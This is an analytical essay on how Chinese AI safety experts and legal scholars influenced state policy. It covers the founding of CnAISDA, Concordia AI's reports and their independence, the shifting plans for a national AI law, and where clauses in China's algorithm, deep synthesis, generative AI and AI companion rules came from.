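CnAISDA is the clearest case of these advisers getting something they wanted. Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some of China's leading AI thinkers soon wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Several Chinese panellists supported creating an institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Competing groups then founded organisations in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.

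Zeng was one of the contenders. In September 2024 he showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. CnAISDA appeared under that Chinese name five months later in Paris, on the sidelines of an international AI summit. So at least one adviser knew its name and rough purpose well before the public did.

Fu announced CnAISDA at the summit and explained it in the *South China Morning Post*, although its website does not list her. Yao brought scientific standing, a public letter of praise from Xi, and contacts abroad from co-convening the International Dialogues. Xue's institute co-hosted the launch. All three work at Tsinghua, and CnAISDA's office appears to be there too, judging by its listed telephone number and address.

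Fu's article also shows how an adviser can serve both AI safety and Chinese industry. She called for the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her position was good for Chinese industry because China has many of the world's leading open-source developers.

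How the group won over the government is less clear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which department gave it. They mention the National Development and Reform Commission as a possibility. They also think the government's main motive was probably to gain a place in international discussions. If so, the advisers won its support by offering something it already wanted and they were well qualified to provide.

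CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. But in June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. The network does not test AI models itself, though several members do, and it showed few signs of taking on any domestic role.

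The name is revealing too. Safety comes before development in English and after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of the network's standing at home. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The plenary put its concerns before a large domestic audience at an event the premier had opened, which was some sign of standing. Still, in October 2025 AI Frontiers described an all-star team with limited resources, and the advisers had no power to inspect anyone's models.

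### What Concordia AI counts

Much of what English-speaking readers know about these experts comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Its series *State of AI Safety in China* began in October 2023 with a survey of about 160 pages. The May 2024 edition has 107 slides, and the latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website.

The reports cover "frontier" risks, meaning those from the most capable general models and from narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. This scope needs explaining in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. Concordia excludes autonomous weapons, and it excludes the protection of AI systems from theft or attack except where this overlaps with misuse or robustness. A scholar who had transformed China's data protection rules could therefore barely appear in the reports.

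The 2024 edition has explicit rules for technical research. Concordia collected frontier safety papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and noted the last two or three names on each, since these people usually guide the work. A research group counted as "key" if one such person had at least three papers, and eleven groups qualified. The previous edition listed 13, but its criteria were less strict. Output had since grown from about six papers a month to nearly 15.

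Concordia's section on expert opinion sorts statements by subject: international cooperation, minimum spending on safety, AI and biology, and warnings in Party venues. It names the speakers and often their positions, but gives no rule for whom to include. A scientist who thought safety concerns were overblown had no obvious heading to appear under, however senior. The section is therefore good evidence that some influential people held certain views, but poor evidence of how common those views were. Concordia itself described the group that agreed on red lines as small.

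Official experts disagree. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control but ranked the problem as medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. An official who preferred to focus on growth could cite that advice as easily as Xue's.

Between October 2023 and May 2024, several prominent experts supported the idea that AI companies should devote a minimum share of their money or staff, between 10% and 20%, to safety. Researchers in policy circles also started writing about AI and biological risk. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, also raised the danger of losing control of AI in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

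In its section on domestic government, however, Concordia found no new binding rules on frontier AI over those months and no apparent focus on frontier safety among the top leaders. TC260 had finished a security standard for generative AI that mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but included no concrete measures against them. Its tests dealt mostly with content. For example, developers had to sample at least 4,000 items of training data, and 96% had to pass.

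Concordia did find smaller signs of change. The national science foundation had invited its first applications for research on aligning AI with human values, and one of these programmes had a total budget of 3 million yuan. Local governments had added safety provisions to policies mainly intended to speed up development. Together, the two sections show experts growing more alarmed over half a year while binding national rules on the same risks did not change. Six months is a short time for a legislature but not for the CAC, as its rules on recommendation algorithms had shown.

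The field has grown since. Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026 and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The rise from 11 groups to 28 may not all be growth, because a change of definition had altered the total before. The article cites the writer Nick Corvino, who argues that independent safety researchers in China have almost no money and that the rules favour work inside established institutions. If he is right, most future advisers will come from institutions the state already funds or supervises.

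### An observer who takes part

Concordia states in the 2024 edition that it takes no money from governments or political groups, but that it advises on policy in China and has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It was also deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four government departments oversee. The committee was working on a safety standard for AI coding models at the time. The report calls the committee the alliance's most active body on frontier safety, which may be correct, but Concordia is not a disinterested judge.

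The overlap also affects the evidence. Sheehan cites a full-day forum on AI safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2023, which Concordia co-hosted, as a sign of growing Chinese concern. Concordia held another forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where Xue and Zhou Bowen spoke. An organisation that invites senior people to discuss extreme risks, and then records that they are discussing them, is partly measuring its own work. Their opinions are real, but how often they express them depends on who is organising events.

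It also means that sources are less independent than they look, since the same small office may have worked on three English-language accounts that agree about Chinese experts. Concordia arranged the English translation of the CASS draft. Jason Zhou, who assessed that draft for DigiChina, co-wrote the 2024 report with Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse. Ng was on the writing team of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for which Zeng served on the advisory panel, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng again.

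None of this gives much reason to doubt Concordia's facts, most of which come from public documents that others can check. It would be more worrying if Concordia regularly exaggerated the influence of the people it works with, but it plainly did not do so in at least one case. When it reported on frontier risk at the World Internet Conference, a large annual event in China, it judged that experts were driving the discussion and that the top leaders had not yet taken it up.

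## What the state did with the advice

China's State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, kept it there in 2024 and dropped it in 2025. In 2026 officials began promising comprehensive legislation again. Law professors were publishing complete drafts for most of this time, so the plans give some idea of how much those drafts influenced the official agenda. The rules that agencies adopted are better evidence of how advice affected content, because researchers have traced where some of their clauses came from.

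### The bill that left the list

The 2023 and 2024 plans listed a draft AI law among the bills being prepared for submission to the NPC Standing Committee, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The 2025 plan named no AI bill. AI Safety in China (2025) translated the new wording and said it appeared to be a step back. Officials returned to the subject the following year.

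| Date | Source | Position on AI legislation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council plan | A draft AI law, in preparation for the Standing Committee |
| May 2024 | State Council plan | The same |
| May 2025 | State Council plan | "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" |
| 12 March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong | Faster research on AI legislation |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | Faster "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
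| 31 July 2026 | Jiang Yi, planning agency | Faster progress on the "AI law" |
| 3 November 2026 | Wang Ruomeng, planning agency | Faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

The Standing Committee's plans changed much less. It called for "legislative projects" on AI's healthy development in 2024 and used similar words in 2025 and 2026. The State Council's retreat in 2025 therefore brought its plans into line with the legislature's vaguer language.

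The promise of May 2026 was also weaker than it sounds, because it appeared only in the plan's preface. The list of bills below it, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), has 14 due for submission, each with a named drafting agency, and 28 more in preparation. None of the 42 is an AI law. A catch-all clause on "new productive forces" could cover one, but the plan did not publicly assign a ministry to write it. The State Council does sometimes publicly name scholars as drafters. In the same translation, the Ministry of Justice shares the drafting of a regulation on supply chain security with the China Law Society, an official association of legal scholars and practitioners.

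He Rong's statement in March, reported in Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), committed the government only to research. Jiang, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency), brought back the name "AI law" in July, according to the technology site TMTPost. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he also wanted China to offer a distinctively Chinese model of AI governance. According to Caixin, Wang, a deputy director in the same agency, described two tracks in November: the comprehensive legislation, and a set of laws and rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

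No bill had followed by the end of November. On 6 November the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted several laws, none of them on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for public comments on 12 measures to make it easier to use data lawfully for AI, Xinhua reported. The measures belong to Wang's second track.

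### Who prompted whom

AI Safety in China says the State Council's 2023 announcement "triggered" the scholars' drafts, and the dates fit. Zhou Hui's team at CASS published its first version two months later. The pattern recurred in 2026. The Nanjing scholars released their draft four weeks after the justice minister spoke. The Zhejiang team published in September after nearly half a year of work, so it must have started around the time of her statement or soon after.

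This is evidence about timing, not content. Officials could have announced a law and then borrowed its provisions from professors, but nobody can check because there is no official draft to compare. Scholars may also have lobbied privately for the 2023 entry.

The State Council's removal of the AI bill in 2025 is more informative, because it shows that having good drafts available was not enough to keep the law on the agenda. By then two groups had published complete texts, one of them in its third version, and officials from the legislature and several ministries had attended a discussion of the other.

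It is unclear whether scholars helped bring about its return. Zhou Hui had called for urgent legislation in late 2025, and AI Safety in China describes a wave of legal publications on an AI law in spring 2026. The word "foundational" in Wang's November statement resembles the Nanjing group's proposal for a short "basic law", but the word is too common to show that the group influenced him, and most of the rest of his statement closely follows the State Council's own plan from May.

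### One law or many

Zhang Linghan defended the 2025 change even though she had led the CUPL draft. In essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, she argued that China's approach was evolving and had not stalled. She wrote that a legislative plan is not a rigid blueprint and that AI calls for changes across the legal system. In her view, lawmakers could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, regulators could make small, targeted rules, and comprehensive legislation could come later.

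A legislative official had said much the same thing ten months earlier, in July 2024. Wang Hongyu, who ran the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, told a conference in Beijing that lawmakers should first extend existing law to cover AI, for example to the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council could then legislate for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles, and "small, fast, and nimble" laws could deal with urgent problems. He warned that China could lose its competitive edge if it pursued safety too far. Geopolitechs, which recorded the speech, concluded that an AI law was at least two or three years away.

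The State Council's plan still listed the AI law when Wang spoke, so the legislature's staff were becoming less keen on a quick statute well before the plan changed. Zhang's essays therefore look more like an explanation of existing policy than advice that produced it, although scholars could have persuaded Wang's office before he spoke. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that one of her examples, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, reached the Standing Committee in August 2026 with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. But the police ministry drafted that revision, and Zhang had cited it as work already under way.

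Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS has made the fullest case for starting with separate rules. He told Legal Daily that narrow rules had already dealt with practical problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. Industries use AI in very different ways, so a law covering them all might contain little but general principles. National lawmakers could also learn from court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes. He would delay a single law until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules are working.

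Local governments have begun to supply some of that experience. In October 2026 the Xinhua news magazine Liaowang described local AI legislation as early exploration for later safety rules.

Two articles in state media in April 2026 were more negative. They said that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and that passing one was "not advisable", because a systematic statute would be too rigid for such fast-changing technology. That they appeared so soon after the minister's promise suggests officials either had not settled the question or were willing to let people argue about it.

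Zhou Hui responded that waiting also has disadvantages. In an essay summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, he described the existing rules as fragmented, with weak enforcement, poor coordination and unclear authority. He rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, because he considered the risks systemic, and argued that a country without a law would have less say over global rules. He also wanted the State Council to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of AI that could threaten human survival. Zhou admitted that China's legal scholars had not agreed on the need for a comprehensive law.

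The short Nanjing draft avoids the complaint about rigidity but is more vulnerable to Zhi's objection, because a law short enough to last may not settle much. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, proposes a national law that sets out which values everyone in the industry must consider, who decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. Such a law would have real content without describing any particular technology.

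Zhi and Zhou both want a single comprehensive law and disagree mainly about when to pass it. Over the next three to five years, Zhi would first clarify who is liable for harm and move the rules on algorithm registration and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation, which is a large part of what such a law would do.

Officials have so far sided with both scholars, promising a comprehensive law while continuing to issue separate rules. Zhi called data the area where the shortage of rules held industry back most, and the National Data Administration published its draft measures less than five months later. But the State Council had already put data first among its AI priorities in May, and Zhi cited that plan in the interview. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines Zhi's and Dai's answers without marking who said what, and much of it reads like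 a statement of national policy.

### Where the first algorithm rules came from

Sheehan has done the most detailed work on the origins of adopted rules. His 2024 study covers the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content. He searched state newspapers for the first appearance of key terms, and used a corporate report, an industry alliance's slide deck and the manual for the government's algorithm registry. He also talked to advisers who had taken part in the drafting.

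The process began with the Party's worries about online content. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, the company behind the news app Toutiao, told a magazine that his app did not need an editor-in-chief. *People's Daily* published a rebuttal the same month and three attacks on recommendation algorithms the following September. Regulators then punished the company. Deepfakes became an issue in 2019, after someone replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a television drama.

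The CAC turned to technical institutes next. In early 2019 it had the industry alliance set up a committee under the industry ministry's think tank, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. The committee wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems and a pledge in which companies promised to respect users' choices. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for regulation of both technologies, a call that Sheehan considers a success for the CAC's lobbying. The regulations were drafted in 2021 and 2022.

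Sheehan found that the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and that it asks some of them to write parts of the text. This gives experts substantial access, but only a few clauses have an identifiable origin.

The protections for delivery workers are the best evidence of scholarly influence. Sun Ping, Zheng Guanghai and other sociologists had spent years studying how algorithms set riders' routes and pay, and a 2020 magazine article drew on their work. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan explicitly that the article and the outcry over it had led to the clauses. Journalists had carried the scholars' findings to the public, and the CAC responded to public anger rather than to advice from the scholars.

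Other parts of the state had also acted before the CAC released its draft in August 2021. The State Council called for fairer delivery algorithms in July, and seven agencies issued guidance later that month. Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality made such measures welcome. Still, delivery workers had been striking for years without getting these protections, and police had often detained strike leaders. The research and the article probably affected at least the timing.

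Expert influence on the algorithm registry is much less certain. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, publicly proposed one in 2016, the earliest such call that Sheehan found. During the CAC's consultations, a different expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms its agencies use. But China already kept registers of many things, from websites to construction projects, and the CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019, so officials could have thought of an algorithm registry without either expert. Liu's proposal resembles the eventual registry, and the New York example reached the regulator, but neither fact shows where the idea came from.

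The most distinctive borrowing was the term "deep synthesis", which came from Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media until May 2020, when Tencent's research institute proposed it as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". The Central Committee was still using "deepfake" that December, but the CAC's draft regulation of January 2022 used Tencent's term. Sheehan could not establish how the term came to be in the draft. The new term may not have helped Tencent much, since the regulation covered far more kinds of AI-generated content than deepfakes.

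The CAC's draft had no clause against using algorithms for unfair competition. One appeared in the final version after the market regulator, which enforces competition law, joined as a signatory. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for it.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final version in July. The two texts differ on several important points.

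| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products to serve the public | Public services only, with an express exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
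| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Corrective measures, including retraining, with no three-month limit |

No developer could guarantee that everything its large language model produced was true, so the April wording was close to a ban if the CAC took it literally. The July measures instead require developers to try to make the output accurate.

Of the cases on record, this one comes closest to a regulator changing its mind under criticism. The CAC rewrote the text after publicly committing itself and facing public objections from scholars. But companies had even stronger reasons to object, the planning agency signed the final version, and China's leaders were becoming more worried about economic growth. Sheehan describes economic and technological shifts, intense intellectual debate and disputes between agencies over those months, but does not say how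 much each contributed. Crediting a scholar with a particular change would require a dated comment proposing the new wording, or an official's account of where it came from.

The group of advisers may also have changed. Sheehan infers that one CAC bureau drafted the two earlier regulations and another drafted the generative AI measures. Each bureau tends to have its own network of experts, so a scholar who helped with the 2021 rules may not have advised on the 2023 rules.

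Those who had argued for a lighter text got one, but in practice companies still needed the regulator's approval. Although the measures left the registration procedure formally unchanged, officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. A registry meant to collect information came to work more like a licensing system. A draft technical standard from October 2023 then set thresholds for passing, including acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts.

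### What dropped out of later rules

The rules on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 also changed between draft and final text. The December draft had required a human to take over in dangerous situations, such as when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking. According to AI Safety in China, the final rules require only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. They also exempt everyday tools such as tutoring bots. Protection for children became stricter, with a complete ban on virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI had expected the agencies to remove requirements that companies would struggle to meet on a large scale. These practical difficulties are enough to explain the softer provisions without assuming that scholars influenced them.

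By contrast, the state made its requirement for AI ethics committees stricter. A draft had told institutions to set them up "where conditions permit", but ten bodies led by the industry ministry removed that qualification from the final version in April 2026.

The national standard on generative AI left out the earlier document's passage on deception, self-replication and weapons, although scientists had warned about these dangers. The passage was removed during drafting and did not return in the final version of April 2025, AI Safety in China reported. The final version covers 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct.

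Some of their concerns have since reappeared in technical work. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Zhou Bowen's new working group there may have influenced this. But Chinese cybersecurity authorities had already issued several warnings in response to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that drew a surge of attention early in the year.
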